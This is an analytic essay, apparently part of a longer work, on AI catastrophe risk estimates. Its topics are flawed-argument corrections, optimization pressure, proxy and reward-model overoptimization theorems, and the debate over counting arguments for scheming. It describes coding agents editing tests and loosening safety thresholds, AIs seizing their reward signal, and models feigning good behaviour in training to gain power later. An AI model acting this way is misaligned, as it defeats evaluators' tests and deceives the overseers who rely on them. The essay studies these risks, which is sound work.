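An estimate can also be wrong because the reasoning behind it is flawed. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008) point out in *Probing the Improbable* that an expert's figure is the probability of a catastrophe if the expert's argument is sound. Calculating the overall probability with the law of total probability also requires the probability that the argument is sound and the probability of a catastrophe if it isn't.

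Suppose a report puts the risk of disaster from some experiment at one in a billion. If there is a one in a thousand chance that the report is flawed, and a one in a thousand chance of disaster if it is, the risk is about one in a million, a thousand times the report's estimate. Ord and colleagues think that even a one in a thousand chance of a flaw may be too low. They cite a study's estimate that between one in a thousand and one in a hundred medical papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones.

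The correction can lower a high estimate or raise a low one. Suppose someone thinks an argument about AI is 80% likely to be sound, and would put the risk of catastrophe at 20% if it weren't. If the argument puts the risk at 95%, their estimate should be 80% (0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 20%). If it puts the risk at 1%, their estimate should be 4.8%. With these values, their estimate will always be between 4% and 84%, whatever risk the argument implies.

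For moderate estimates, the direction of the adjustment depends on the fallback, just as it depends on *q* with the catch-all. So the frequency of flawed arguments is a good reason to distrust both Yampolskiy's 99.9% and LeCun's figure of below 0.01%, but someone at 10% can't work out from it whether to raise or lower their estimate.

The fallback is what someone would still believe after learning that one particular argument was wrong. They may have other reasons for worry or comfort, so it isn't the estimate of a person who knows nothing about AI. Ord and colleagues recommend looking for independent arguments, because these are less likely to fail together. If two independent arguments each support 95% and each has a 20% chance of being flawed, there is a 4% chance that both are flawed. A person who would accept 95% if either argument was sound, and 20% otherwise, should then estimate 92%.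 If both arguments rest on the same assumption about how AI systems behave, the second adds much less.

People should also check whether an estimate already includes this correction. Carlsmith says he tried, roughly, to allow for his general doubts when he set the probabilities of his premises. Discounting his total for the same doubts would count them twice.

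## Whether optimization pressure turns gaps in a plan into failures

The calculations so far mostly assume that events hit a gap in a safety plan only by chance. Pessimists think a powerful AI is more like a burglar who tries every window until one opens. Even an AI with no wish to do harm, they argue, searches many options for the one that scores best on its objective. If the planners overlooked an option that scores very well and does great damage, the search will find it more often than chance would. *Optimization pressure* is how hard such a search pushes toward a high score. It can come from training or from an agent's own planning.

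Suppose an AI can choose among 1,000 options, ten of which are disastrous. A random choice leads to disaster 1% of the time. If the disastrous options score no better or worse than the others, always choosing the top scorer also leads to disaster 1% of the time, however thorough the search. But if all ten are among the twenty highest scorers, in no particular order, the chance of disaster is 50%. Optimization pressure therefore makes a gap more dangerous only if exploiting the gap improves the score.

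### Unforeseen maxima and patches

Yudkowsky calls this kind of gap an *unforeseen maximum*. In the Arbital article of that name, someone gives an AI the goal of producing smiles, expecting it to make people happy. A sufficiently powerful AI could produce far more smiles by turning all the matter within reach into molecular smiley faces.

Let U be the score that the AI maximizes and V the value of an option to its programmers. Of the options the programmers can think of, A has the highest U and also a high V. The AI searches a larger set that includes A and an option they missed, B, which has a higher U and a much lower V. Adding options to a set can never lower the highest U in it, but it can lower the V of the winning option by any amount. Tests on a weaker system may go well simply because B is not yet available to it.

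Experts have overlooked such options. At a 2009 conference, the AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed that an AI should maximize its improvement at compressing the data from its senses, which he thought would lead it to do science and make art. Yudkowsky answered that the AI would score higher by building devices that encrypt long strings of ones or zeros and then reveal the keys. Encrypted data look random and barely compress, but with the key they shrink to almost nothing. Arbital gives a similar case involving AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical design for a general AI, which no real computer could run. Hutter imagined that AIXI's creators would control its reward signal and use it to train AIXI. His student Nick Hay pointed out that AIXI could get more reward by seizing control of the signal.

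Arbital suggests that people may miss these options because, when they look for ways to reach a goal, they look for ones they would like themselves. If so, the options missing from a planner's list are worse on average than those on it, which is a reason to set *q*, the chance of catastrophe under the catch-all, above the listed average. But the evidence is thin. Both cases concern designs that nobody built, and in both a second person found the gap just by thinking about it, which gives some reason for confidence in outside review.

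When programmers forbid a bad option, the AI may choose whatever is closest to it. This is called the *nearest unblocked strategy* problem. Suppose an AI with the goal of making people happy plans to give them heroin. Its programmers add a penalty for heroin, so it switches to cocaine. They add penalties for every drug on the official list, and it starts designing a new one. Whatever made heroin score well also makes similar options score well. Programmers could list every option in tic-tac-toe, where the board has only nine squares, but they can't describe every option similar to heroin in advance.

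A commenter on *Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches* objects that the people who patch today's chatbots know their systems well enough to write fairly general patches and to tell when they should fix the model itself. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, agree that designers can usually rule out a particular failure once they have identified it, but think there are too many possible failures to list beforehand. Both points can be true, because patching works well as long as people can notice each new failure and it is small enough to survive.

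### When the objective leaves something out

A *proxy* is a measurable stand-in for what people really want. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, prove that maximizing one can be worse than doing nothing. Their model makes these assumptions:

- People care about several attributes of the world and always prefer more of each.
- The proxy rewards some of these attributes and ignores at least one.
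- The attributes compete for limited resources, so more of one eventually means less of another.
- The proxy never changes, and the AI pushes it as high as it will go.

Their first theorem is that if the world settles into a final state, every ignored attribute ends up at its lowest possible value. If one were still above its minimum, the AI could lower it and use the freed resources to increase something the proxy rewards, so the state wouldn't be final. The true value of the outcome falls below any given level if, in addition, changing the world far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or undesirable, and at least one ignored attribute can fall far enough.

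They illustrate the model with a system that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community, and the true value is the sum of the four. Limited attention and screen space mean that the squares of the four numbers can add up to at most 100. The proxy counts only revenue and engagement. With invented starting values and a minimum of zero for each attribute, the system could develop like this:

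| Stage | Revenue and engagement, each | Diversity and well-being, each | Proxy | True value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Start | 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Halfway | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| End | 7.1 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

Optimizing the proxy helps at first, because the system started with too little revenue and engagement. Later it does harm, leaving the designers worse off than if they had never switched the system on. Someone watching only the proxy would see steady improvement throughout.

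The final loss in this example is small because the ignored attributes can't fall below zero. The model would predict an AI catastrophe only if the proxy ignored something whose minimum is terrible, such as human survival or people's control over their future. The outcome also depends heavily on whether the proxy ignores an attribute or merely undervalues it. If the proxy gave diversity and well-being half their proper weight, the system would settle at a true value of about 19, well above where it started. Optimists can therefore accept the theorem and still expect a good outcome if training on human text and feedback gives an AI at least some concern for most of what people value.

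Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove that two methods can prevent this failure. If the AI keeps every attribute the proxy omits at its starting level, any gain on a suitable proxy is a real gain. But a designer who can't list everything people value will struggle to build an AI that leaves the unlisted things alone. Alternatively, people can revise the proxy at regular intervals so that it always covers what they currently care about most. This works if the AI wastes no resources, changes the world slowly compared with how fast people react, and doesn't interfere with the revisions.

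### How far pressure helps

Researchers can measure this effect in language models. Companies often train a *reward model* to predict which of two answers people will prefer, then train a chatbot to score well on it. The reward model is only a proxy for people's preferences, and optimizing too heavily for its score can make the answers worse.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, worked out the shape of this decline. Since human judgments are expensive, they used a large reward model in place of people and treated its scores as the truth. It labeled 100,000 pairs of answers, from which smaller reward models learned. These then served as proxies. One way to apply pressure was *best-of-n* sampling, in which a language model writes *n* answers and the proxy picks its favorite. The distance *d* from the original behavior is the square root of the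 Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. For best-of-*n* sampling, the KL divergence is ln *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*, and the true reward follows:

R(d) = d × (a − b × d)

The constants *a* and *b* depend on the proxy, and a reward of zero is what the original model earns on average. The first term represents real improvement, and the second grows faster and eventually outweighs it. With *a* = 1 and *b* = 0.1, the curve passes through these points:

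| Distance *d* | Answers to choose from | True reward |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | about 6 | 0.9 |
| 3.2 | about 60,000 | 2.2 |
| 5 | about 200 billion | 2.5 |
| 10 | about 7 × 10⁴³ | 0 |
| 12 | about 10⁶³ | −2.4 |

These constants are only illustrative. With them, the true reward would still be rising at 60,000 answers, the most that Gao and colleagues used in a best-of-*n* experiment. In their actual experiments, the true reward rose and then fell. They chose the formula after seeing results up to *n* = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to 60,000. Reinforcement learning gave a similar curve, with log *d* replacing the second *d* in the formula.

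One result counts against the simplest version of the pessimists' argument. A language model with 6 billion parameters exploited the proxy no more than one with 1.2 billion, and its true reward peaked at almost the same distance from the original model. So in this experiment the harm depended on how much pressure the researchers applied and how good the proxy was, not on how capable the model was. But both models only wrote answers to prompts, so neither could make long plans or tamper with its own scoring.

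Some newer methods learn directly from people's preferences without training a separate reward model, but *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) finds that they can over-optimize too. The formula that describes over-optimization in reinforcement learning also fits these methods' results well, with GPT-4's judgments used in place of the true reward.

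More feedback improves the proxy, but slowly. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) find that the achievable gain grows roughly as √min(log M, K), where *M* is the number of human comparisons and *K* is the KL divergence that training allows. They proved this for a simplified model. In their tests, which used up to 300,000 comparisons, the formula explained 97% to 99% of the variation. Once *K* exceeds roughly log *M*, further optimization pressure doesn't help and may do harm. Doubling the gain requires quadrupling log *M*, so a developer who started with a thousand comparisons would need a trillion.

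### Harmless and ruinous errors

Whether strong pressure does harm also depends on the proxy's errors. Suppose each answer's score is its true quality plus an independent error, and that both follow normal distributions with the same spread. An answer that scores 6 points above average then has an expected true quality 3 points above average, according to a formula in Gao and colleagues' paper. Choosing higher-scoring answers therefore always improves expected quality, but by only half as much as the scores suggest.

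Now suppose the scoring program has a rare bug that adds a million points to an answer whatever its quality. The highest-scoring answers will be those that triggered the bug, and on average they will be no better than the rest. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves a general version of this contrast. A quantity is *heavy-tailed* if the probability of larger values falls more slowly than any exponential curve, and *light-tailed* otherwise. If quality and error are independent and light-tailed, and quality has no upper limit, then reducing the penalty on KL divergence, a measure of how far the model has moved from the original, lets true quality rise without limit. If the error is heavy-tailed, a model can reach an enormous average score with no improvement in quality. The penalty won't prevent this, because the model needs to trigger the error only very rarely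 and can otherwise behave almost exactly as before.

Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in two open reward models by scoring tens of thousands of texts and searching for unusually high-scoring ones. The results mostly suggested light tails, though one test was ambiguous. This is reassuring for those two models, but the proof of safety also requires the errors to be independent of quality, which they think is probably false in practice. They also warn that future sources of reward could have heavier tails. A reward with an upper limit would prevent the problem they describe.

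In their title, "catastrophic" means only that the trained model is no better than the one the developers started with. That outcome would waste the training but hurt nobody. Real harm would require something more, such as the competition for resources in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model.

Marklund and colleagues consider an AI that maximizes a fixed objective defined by outcomes. For example, it might get credit for curing cancer without being told how. They define catastrophe as performance below a safety threshold that lies between two levels. The upper level is the best a system can do with no information about the world or people's wishes, as with an untrained robot that falls over. The lower level is what results when a very capable system maximizes an objective unrelated to what people want. Random behavior is therefore safe in their model, and the danger comes from competence.

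Their main theorem gives the least information about people's wishes that an objective must contain to be safe:

information ≥ (1/p) × D(s, e)

Here each outcome has some chance of being within the AI's reach, averaged over the situations the AI might face, and *p* is the highest of these averages. *D* is the KL divergence between two yes-or-no events with probabilities *s* and *e*, where *s* is the safety threshold and *e* reflects how well a capable AI does with an unrelated objective. If *s* is 0.5, *e* is 0.001 and *p* is one in a million, the minimum is about 4 million bits, or half a megabyte, which any developer could supply. Marklund and colleagues think the real requirement is vastly larger. In their example of a coding agent, describing one safe outcome might take terabytes, and a safe objective would have to cover millions or billions of outcomes because most might be out of reach.

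So the theorem turns a vague worry into a question about two quantities, but nobody has measured either. It also assumes that learning the value of one outcome reveals nothing about the value of others. A second version allows groups of similar outcomes to share a value, but still assumes that learning one group's value reveals nothing about another's. Language models generalize much more than that, though nobody knows whether they generalize correctly in situations far from their training.

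### Models that game their tests

Marklund and colleagues imagine a coding agent that runs an electricity grid and is rewarded for keeping outages low and passing simulated tests. Most outages happen when a safety system shuts part of the grid down, so the agent loosens the safety thresholds. It then changes the simulator so its code still passes. They compare this with reports of real coding agents that edit tests to raise their scores, and cite a 2026 benchmark by Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini that measures how readily language models exploit flawed tests.

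Cheating of this kind can now make a model's ability hard to measure. METR, a research organization that evaluates AI systems, estimates a model's *time horizon*. This is how long a task takes a skilled person when the model has a 50% chance of completing it. In June 2026, METR reported that one model's time horizon was 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR scored cheating.

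This is good evidence that capable models find gaps in real tests, often enough to change the result. It is weaker evidence about catastrophe, because the evaluators noticed the cheating and a spoiled measurement does little damage in itself. But safety plans rely on tests to decide whether a model is ready for release. Evaluators can't tell from the cheating they catch how much they miss, and if a model can exploit those tests without evaluators noticing, passing them is little evidence that it is safe.

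### Stopping early

Developers can limit the pressure they apply. All the curves above rise before they fall, so a developer who stops in time gets the benefit without the harm. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, penalizing KL divergence had much the same effect as stopping early. Marklund and colleagues prove that, under a mild condition, even a little information about people's wishes can give an objective that does some good, provided the AI's capabilities are limited enough. They call this Goldilocks' Law. Arbital recommends *mild optimization*, in which the AI settles for a good enough score, but adds that a bad plan could still get a good enough score.

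Knowing when to stop optimizing is hard. Gao and colleagues could see where the true reward peaked because they treated a second reward model as the truth. Real developers mostly see the proxy reward, which keeps rising after the true reward starts to fall. They can have people check some answers, but this gets harder as the work becomes more difficult. Aouad and colleagues' formula suggests a limit that developers could set in advance, but only for the kind of training the paper studied. A limit on training also doesn't limit how many plans an agent considers once it is in use. Companies also have a reason to keep optimizing, because a more constrained system can do less.

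Early stopping is therefore a strong objection to treating the theorems as a forecast, since they describe what happens when optimization is pushed to its limit. It protects people as long as they are content with the systems that a safe level of optimization produces.

### What trained models actually pursue

Another objection is that training makes high-scoring behavior more likely but doesn't necessarily give the model the goal of scoring well. A model that learned to write clear answers because they scored well may keep writing them without aiming for a score. Companies usually stop training a model before they release it, and the released model isn't explicitly maximizing anything. Marklund and colleagues acknowledge this limit on their result and leave to future research whether released models still behave as if they were maximizing something.

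But training is also a search, and it can exploit a gap without the model intending anything. If raters tend to prefer answers that agree with them, training will produce a model that flatters them. A model that isn't pursuing a high score may have other goals, and planning to achieve them is a search too. If its goals leave out something important, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's argument applies to those goals too.

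The objection makes the theorems less relevant to today's models, which behave consistently in some respects and erratically in others. A model that follows habits more than goals puts little pressure on any particular gap in a plan. The evidence of cheating on tests suggests that some models pursue scores, at least on coding tasks, but it doesn't establish how widely they do so. Developers now train models on longer tasks and reward them for results, which seems likely to make them more goal-directed.

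### Searching for gaps on behalf of safety

Optimization can also help defenders. An Anthropic model helped find an attack on the HAWK signature system before anyone had to rely on HAWK. AI systems could look for weaknesses in safety plans in the same way and search for better training methods, in which case optimization pressure would also make helpful surprises more likely.

How much searching for gaps helps depends on how thorough the search is. Suppose a plan has ten serious gaps and defenders have a 90% chance of finding and fixing each one, independently of the others. The chance that they fix all ten is 35%. If their chance of fixing each gap is 99%, the chance that they fix all ten rises to 90%. An AI that exploits gaps needs only one, but defenders can search first, try many times and use tools that look for different kinds of flaws.

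Defenders also need a way to score what their search finds. This is easy in cryptography, because an attack either recovers the secret or it doesn't. Proposals for aligning a superhuman AI are much harder to score, and an AI that searches for ones people find convincing may produce some that don't work. Similarly, developers who train a model until it passes every test they have are optimizing for test results, which are only a proxy for safety. Optimization therefore helps defenders most where they can check the results, as with software flaws, and least with aligning superhuman AI, the problem that most worries pessimists.

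### Surprises that no search is looking for

The argument applies to surprises that a search can find and that improve its score. These include flaws in tests, loopholes in rules, poorly protected computers and plans that satisfy an instruction while defeating its purpose. A pessimist has reason to expect these to cause harm more often than they would by chance if the system searches widely, its objective leaves out something important and nobody stops it in time.

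Most surprises in politics, economics or science don't depend on an AI searching for gaps in a plan. A war could interrupt the supply of chips, investors could lose interest, or researchers could discover that models generalize human values better than expected. Any of these could raise or lower the risk, and optimization pressure gives no reason to expect one more than the other. The distinction isn't perfectly sharp, because people optimize too. A company looking for a profitable way around a safety law will often find the legal practice closest to the one the law bans.

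In the earlier example, a person gives the catch-all 20% of the probability and puts the chance of catastrophe at 15%, both under the catch-all and on average across the listed possibilities. If a quarter of the catch-all consists of gaps that a search could find and exploit, and optimization pressure raises the chance of catastrophe there from 15% to 55%, then *q* rises from 15% to 25% and the total estimate rises from 15% to 17%. The increase would be larger for someone who thinks such gaps make up more of the catch-all. But a person whose list already includes "an AI exploits a gap that nobody noticed" has counted at least part of this danger, and shouldn't count that part again through the catch-all.

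## Whether most unplanned outcomes are bad

Optimization pressure turns a gap into a disaster only if the AI's objective leaves out something important. Many pessimists think it almost certainly will, because the futures people would want are a tiny share of the possible ones. They are making a *counting argument*, inferring that a kind of outcome is unlikely because it makes up a small share of the possible outcomes. If the argument is sound, an unplanned outcome is very probably bad, and *q*, the chance of catastrophe under the catch-all, should be high.

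The claim that most outcomes are bad can be about all the goals an AI could conceivably have, the goals that training tends to produce, or the futures that follow once an AI has a goal and people respond to it. People often defend one version of the claim and then draw conclusions from another.

### Every conceivable goal

The classic version of the argument is Yudkowsky's 2009 blog post *Value is Fragile*. He claimed that a future would contain "almost nothing of worth" unless it was shaped by goals inherited reliably and in detail from human morality. He argued that human values have many parts and that losing just one can ruin the rest. Aliens who shared nearly all our values but were much harder to bore might spend most of their resources replaying a single perfect experience with tiny variations. He compared this to dialing nine of the ten digits of his phone number correctly, which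 doesn't connect you to someone 90% like him.

*On the fragility of values* argues that values are fragile mainly while someone is still trying to define them. An AI that pursued everything people value, plus an extra aim with little weight, would still produce a good world. One reader also objected that something can be plentiful without anyone aiming for it, as carbon dioxide is today. So a value that the AI's goals leave out may survive unless it competes with something the AI wants.

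Yudkowsky's 2009 claim is also about how much a future is worth, but a dull future in which people survive and govern themselves isn't an AI catastrophe. By 2022 he had set a much lower standard, saying he would accept a powerful AI that did one crucial engineering task with a less than 50% chance of killing over a billion people. He thinks developers will fail to meet even that standard, but the fragility of value alone doesn't show that they will.

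Pessimists usually combine fragility with the *orthogonality thesis*. In the philosopher Nick Bostrom's formulation, more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal (one pursued for its own sake). A superintelligence could care only about making paperclips, and being intelligent wouldn't make it care about anything else. Stuart Armstrong's *General purpose intelligence* defends a version that excludes goals too complex to be feasible and goals that refer to the agent's own intelligence, since an AI that badly wanted to be stupid, for example, might not stay intelligent for long.

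The orthogonality thesis is a good reply to anyone who expects a clever enough machine to become kind automatically. But it is only about which minds are possible, and such claims are easy to satisfy. Arbital's *Mind design space is wide* imagines a designer who faces a billion yes-or-no choices, which allows 2^1,000,000,000 different minds. Any one of them could confirm a claim that some mind has a given property, or refute a claim that all minds do. The thesis could therefore be true whether nearly all the AIs that people build are friendly or nearly none are.

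The claim that intelligent agents with almost any goal can exist doesn't imply that training picks a goal at random. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* points out that Armstrong starts with this claim, then says that high intelligence puts "extremely little constraint" on an agent's goals. Many readers will take this to mean that all goals are about equally likely. A commenter on *Orthogonality is expensive* says that the original claim is trivially true but doesn't prove that all goals are equally likely.

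The pessimists are almost certainly right that most conceivable goals would lead to bad outcomes, since most of those goals have nothing to do with people. Some of them compare a good outcome to the Moon, which covers about one part in 200,000 of the sky. That fraction is a good estimate of how often a rocket fired in a random direction would hit the Moon, but not of how often a guided rocket would. The pessimists who use this comparison reasonably ask developers how they plan to aim, but the answer depends on how training works.

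### Twenty features or one concept

Suppose human values have 20 features, an AI has to learn every one of them, and each has a 90% chance of being learned. If the features are independent, the AI learns all 20 only 12% of the time (0.9²⁰). Much of the force of the fragility argument comes from multiplying in this way. But if one learned concept, such as "what people would want on reflection", carries all the features with it, and the AI has a 90% chance of acquiring that concept as its goal, then it gets all 20 about 90% of the time. What matters is how many separate things the AI has to learn:

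| Concepts the AI must learn separately | Features each one carries | Chance of getting all 20 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 20 | 1 | 12% |
| 10 | 2 | 35% |
| 4 | 5 | 66% |
| 1 | 20 | 90% |

Language models learn from text in which people's values appear together, which is some reason to expect an AI to acquire those values together. But an AI can understand a concept without having it as a goal, and values that are acquired together can also be missed together. An AI with a 10% chance of missing each of 20 independent features would almost never miss more than a handful, but if the features form a single concept, it has a 10% chance of missing all of them.

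Which is worse depends on what people need from the AI. If avoiding catastrophe takes only one of the features, such as wanting people to stay alive and in charge, the chance of success is 90% in every row of the table. Multiplying the chances supports a high estimate of catastrophe only if survival itself requires many separate features.

### The parallel with overfitting

Optimists say that arguments of this kind would also have ruled out modern AI. In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, Belrose and Pope (2024) direct this objection at the fear of *scheming*, in which an AI behaves well in training so that it can later gain power for purposes of its own. A report by Carlsmith explains why someone might expect scheming. An honest AI needs fairly specific goals to score well in training, but a schemer can have almost any goal, because whatever it wants, it will see that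 behaving well for now helps it get there. On this argument, there are "more" possible schemers, so training will probably produce one.

Belrose and Pope apply the same reasoning to overfitting, where it gives a false conclusion. A network *overfits* when it memorizes its training examples and does badly on new ones. A network has to behave in a specific way to do well on new examples, while an overfitting network can do anything else with them. By this reasoning, more networks overfit than don't, so training should nearly always produce one that does. Before deep learning, researchers commonly expected something like this from any model with more adjustable numbers than training examples.

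One example is addition with numbers below 10,000, which has 100 million possible problems and 19,999 possible answers. Researchers trained a network on 992 of the problems. A rule picked at random from all those that fit the 992 would get about one in 20,000 of the other problems right, but real networks generalize to problems they haven't seen. The counting argument also implies that wider networks will do worse on new examples, because they can represent more of the bad rules. In practice, wider networks usually do better and, with suitable settings, never do worse.

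Tom Goldstein and colleagues showed that networks can represent the bad rules, by rewarding networks for failing on a separate set of examples. The resulting networks got near-perfect scores on their training data, but under 53% on new data, where guessing would get 50%. Many of them had weights close to those of the network that ordinary training found, which scored 98.5%. Ordinary training therefore avoids bad networks even when they are nearby.

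Belrose and Pope conclude that counting arguments lack a *measure*, a rule for how much probability each group of possibilities gets. Without one, people fall back on the principle of indifference, which gives every possibility the same probability. That principle works for dice only because people make dice to land on each face equally often, and nobody has designed training to pick evenly among goals.

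Belrose and Pope also offer evidence that networks tend to learn functions whose output changes little when the input changes slightly. A schemer has to switch from good behavior to a bid for power when it sees a subtle sign that it can now succeed, and they think training disfavors such abrupt switches. They add that deep networks work much like collections of shallower ones, which would struggle with the long chains of reasoning that scheming requires.

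They also don't expect a trained AI to keep its goal in a separate slot that could hold any other goal equally well. Such an AI would have to store a lot of information that was useless for its current goal, so training should favor specialized habits. They imagine a hospital system in which one language model proposes plans for operations and a second picks the plan least likely to lead to a malpractice suit. They argue that if the system had more plans to choose from, it wouldn't start blackmailing the hospital into canceling surgery. It would pick strange plans that exploit the second model's errors, such as having the staff clean the operating room forever and never operate. This is reassuring about AIs plotting against people, but much less so about safety in general, since the patients still don't get their operations.

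Belrose and Pope put the chance that scheming emerges spontaneously at perhaps 0.1% or less. Their argument doesn't support a figure that low. Refuting an argument for scheming removes a reason to expect it, but doesn't provide evidence against it. They do offer some evidence in their points about abrupt switches and shallow networks, but they make these points only briefly, and developers have since trained models to reason in much longer chains.

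### Counting programs instead of functions

Hubinger argued in the discussion of *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* that its central parallel rests on a mathematical mistake. The overfitting argument counts functions, meaning complete lists of which answer goes with which question, but he thinks it should count the programs that produce those answers. Every function has many programs, because you can take the shortest one and add bits that do nothing. Among programs of a fixed length, each bit that a function doesn't need can be either 0 or 1, so a function that needs 20 fewer bits has about a million times as many programs (2²⁰).

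This reverses the result for addition. Memorizing 992 answers takes about 14,000 bits, since each is one of 19,999 possibilities, while a program that adds takes far fewer. Although programs that memorize can give any answers to the other problems, programs that add still greatly outnumber them. This way of counting favors simple rules, so the argument correctly predicts that networks generalize.

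So the parallel doesn't refute every counting argument, but Hubinger's correction doesn't show that schemers are common. He agreed that the right thing to count would be settings of a real network's weights, and that nobody understands these well enough to count them. Belrose answered that "more settings produce schemers" is an empirical claim that could easily be false. Her argument is stronger, because anyone who relies on the count needs to produce it.

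The researcher Steven Byrnes defended Hubinger's position after GPT-5 came out in 2025. He argues that counting and simplicity are the same consideration. A program that names a specific goal, such as helpfulness, is longer, and so less simple, than one that leaves the goal blank and lets whatever bits happen to be there fill it in. Almost anything that fills the blank will be a bad goal. Selecting for good scores in training won't remove these goals if the AI can already scheme, because a capable schemer with any goal would give the right answers. A reader who had rated Belrose and Pope's essay +9 in a review lowered the rating to +1 because of Byrnes's comment.

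Byrnes concedes that deception takes more computation than honesty, since the AI has to keep track of both the truth and its story, and that this counts against scheming, though perhaps only slightly. He also agrees that counting arguments provide negligible evidence of doom if AIs can't yet scheme knowingly. His argument is therefore about systems more capable than those whose training researchers have studied.

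### Bob's dinner

Carlsmith, whose report prompted the essay, prefers a "hazy" version of the argument that doesn't rely on an exact count. In this version, there seem to be lots of ways for a model to end up scheming, so the possibility deserves substantial weight unless there is a reason to expect otherwise. He gives the example of Bob, who ate out on Saturday in a city with 1,000 Chinese restaurants, 100 Mexican ones and one Indian one. Treating all the restaurants as equally likely would give a 91% chance that he ate Chinese food, but Carlsmith says only that the probability should be "hefty".

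Suppose you learn that Bob went golfing last week, although the city has 1,000 cinemas and only 100 golf courses. Counting venues would have misled you about his leisure, but you still know nothing about his taste in food. Similarly, the fact that training avoids overfitting is evidence about scheming only if the same preference explains both. The obvious candidate is a preference for simplicity, which Carlsmith points out could favor schemers because their goals can be very simple. But he considers this argument weak and thinks the extra reasoning that scheming requires probably matters more.

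Another commenter noted that networks generalize as well as they do partly because researchers spent years developing methods to prevent overfitting. The commenter suspects that early networks overfitted by default, and the first networks able to scheme may likewise scheme by default until researchers learn how to prevent it. This is a good reason not to treat today's success as an automatic result of training. It is also a reason for alarm if researchers cannot make their early mistakes safely.

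### Goals that training produces

Experiments can test what goals training produces. Langosco and colleagues (2023) trained an AI on a video game in which a coin always lay at the right-hand end of the level. The AI learned to run to the right, and didn't go for the coin when it was somewhere else. Moving the coin in only about 2% of the training games fixed this.

The reader who reviewed Belrose and Pope's essay used the experiment against *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. According to the short answer on the book's website, an AI would pursue something other than what its makers trained it for because there are "many ways to perform well in training". Countless bizarre rules would have fitted the few games with a moved coin, but the AI learned to go for the coin. The reader argued that if the number of ways to score well were enough to make training fail, assistants couldn't follow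 instructions in languages that their instruction training never covered. Another participant replied that, on any reasonable guess about which goals networks tend to learn, those that would generalize badly still vastly outnumber the others.

The coin experiment supports both sides. The AI first learned the wrong goal even though it played perfectly, and the right goal was easy to teach once someone thought of moving the coin. But a developer who never imagined the coin anywhere else would have seen a flawless record and had no reason to change anything. People are in the same position with a possibility they haven't conceived of.

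Natural selection is a similar case. Belrose and Pope say that evolution and training only have to produce systems that behave well in the situations they are likely to meet. A commenter replied that fertility in South Korea has fallen to 0.78 children per woman. Selection favored traits that led people to reproduce, and those traits worked for a very long time, but they are failing in conditions unlike those in which people evolved. Anyone who trusts training to produce safe goals therefore has to consider how much conditions will differ from those in training once AI is powerful.

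*Counting arguments in AI safety*, a post from May 2026, revived the dispute with Bertrand's paradox. The problem is to find the chance that a random straight line joining two points on a circle is longer than a side of an equilateral triangle whose corners lie on that circle. The chance is 1/3 if you pick the line's two ends at random, 1/2 if you pick a random point along a radius and draw the line through it at right angles to the radius, and 1/4 if you pick the line's midpoint at random inside the circle. "A random line" has no single meaning until somebody specifies how to draw it, and the post argues that the same is true of "a random goal".

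A commenter objected that friendly goals would be rare under almost any way of sampling goals, unless someone deliberately builds friendliness in. The post's author replied that, of all the DNA sequences that would produce an animal at least as intelligent as a mouse, only a tiny share would give it legs, yet selection produces legs without much difficulty. In *Counting Arguments and AI*, Gyges likewise compares AI counting arguments with those of creationists, who mistakenly treat evolution as a random draw when they calculate that working proteins are too rare to arise by chance.

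Both comparisons show that a rare outcome can still occur if selection favors it. Legs help an animal survive, and it can't get that benefit by only appearing to have them. But a model that only looks friendly during training may score as well as one that is friendly, so it is less clear that training selects for friendliness.

The commenter and the author ended up closer than they had first seemed. The commenter gave odds, which they admitted were invented: a random superintelligent network is almost certainly unfriendly, one that began by learning from human text has about a 20% chance of being friendly, and further training raises this to perhaps 50%. These odds depend almost entirely on training rather than on the number of possible goals. The author accepted that counting possible goals provides some evidence, which Belrose and Pope deny. Most of the goals that training produces may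 therefore be bad, but the number of possible goals is weak evidence for this, and evidence about training should quickly outweigh it.

### Futures that follow from a goal

An AI with bad goals also needs the power to achieve them. According to Barnett and colleagues, Yudkowsky and Soares expect that once such AIs are more powerful than people, they will kill everyone as a side effect of pursuing their goals. Barnett had disputed this in his 2024 reply to *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*. He thought AIs might well end up as misaligned with people as people are with one another. But he expected them to compromise and trade with people and other AIs, because taking over the world would be hard and risky. He also expected society to spend more on preventing scheming if experiments showed it was common.

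If 60% of the goals that training produces would be disastrous when pursued without restraint, and people manage to restrain or bargain with the AI in 70% of those cases, catastrophe follows 18% of the time (0.6 × 0.3). Most futures in this example avoid catastrophe even though most goals are bad. Pessimists reply that a vastly more powerful AI would have no need to bargain, which would bring the figure close to 60%. The two sides then disagree about how much more powerful than people AI will become and how quickly, which doesn't depend on the number of possible goals.

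### Disturbing a finely tuned plan

A related argument, which doesn't need any claim about goals, is that random changes mainly harm things that are already well arranged. For example, a machine might have ten switches and work better the more of them are set correctly. If all ten are right, flipping any of them makes it worse. If five are right, a random flip is as likely to help as to harm. If only two are right, a random flip helps 80% of the time.

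People need air, food and temperatures within a fairly narrow range, and the Earth provides them. An AI that rebuilt much of the planet without caring about people would probably make it uninhabitable for them. A safety plan that depends on exact conditions is vulnerable for the same reason. If it works only with a particular training method, a cooperative government and a two-year lead over competitors, a change in any of these is likely to weaken it.

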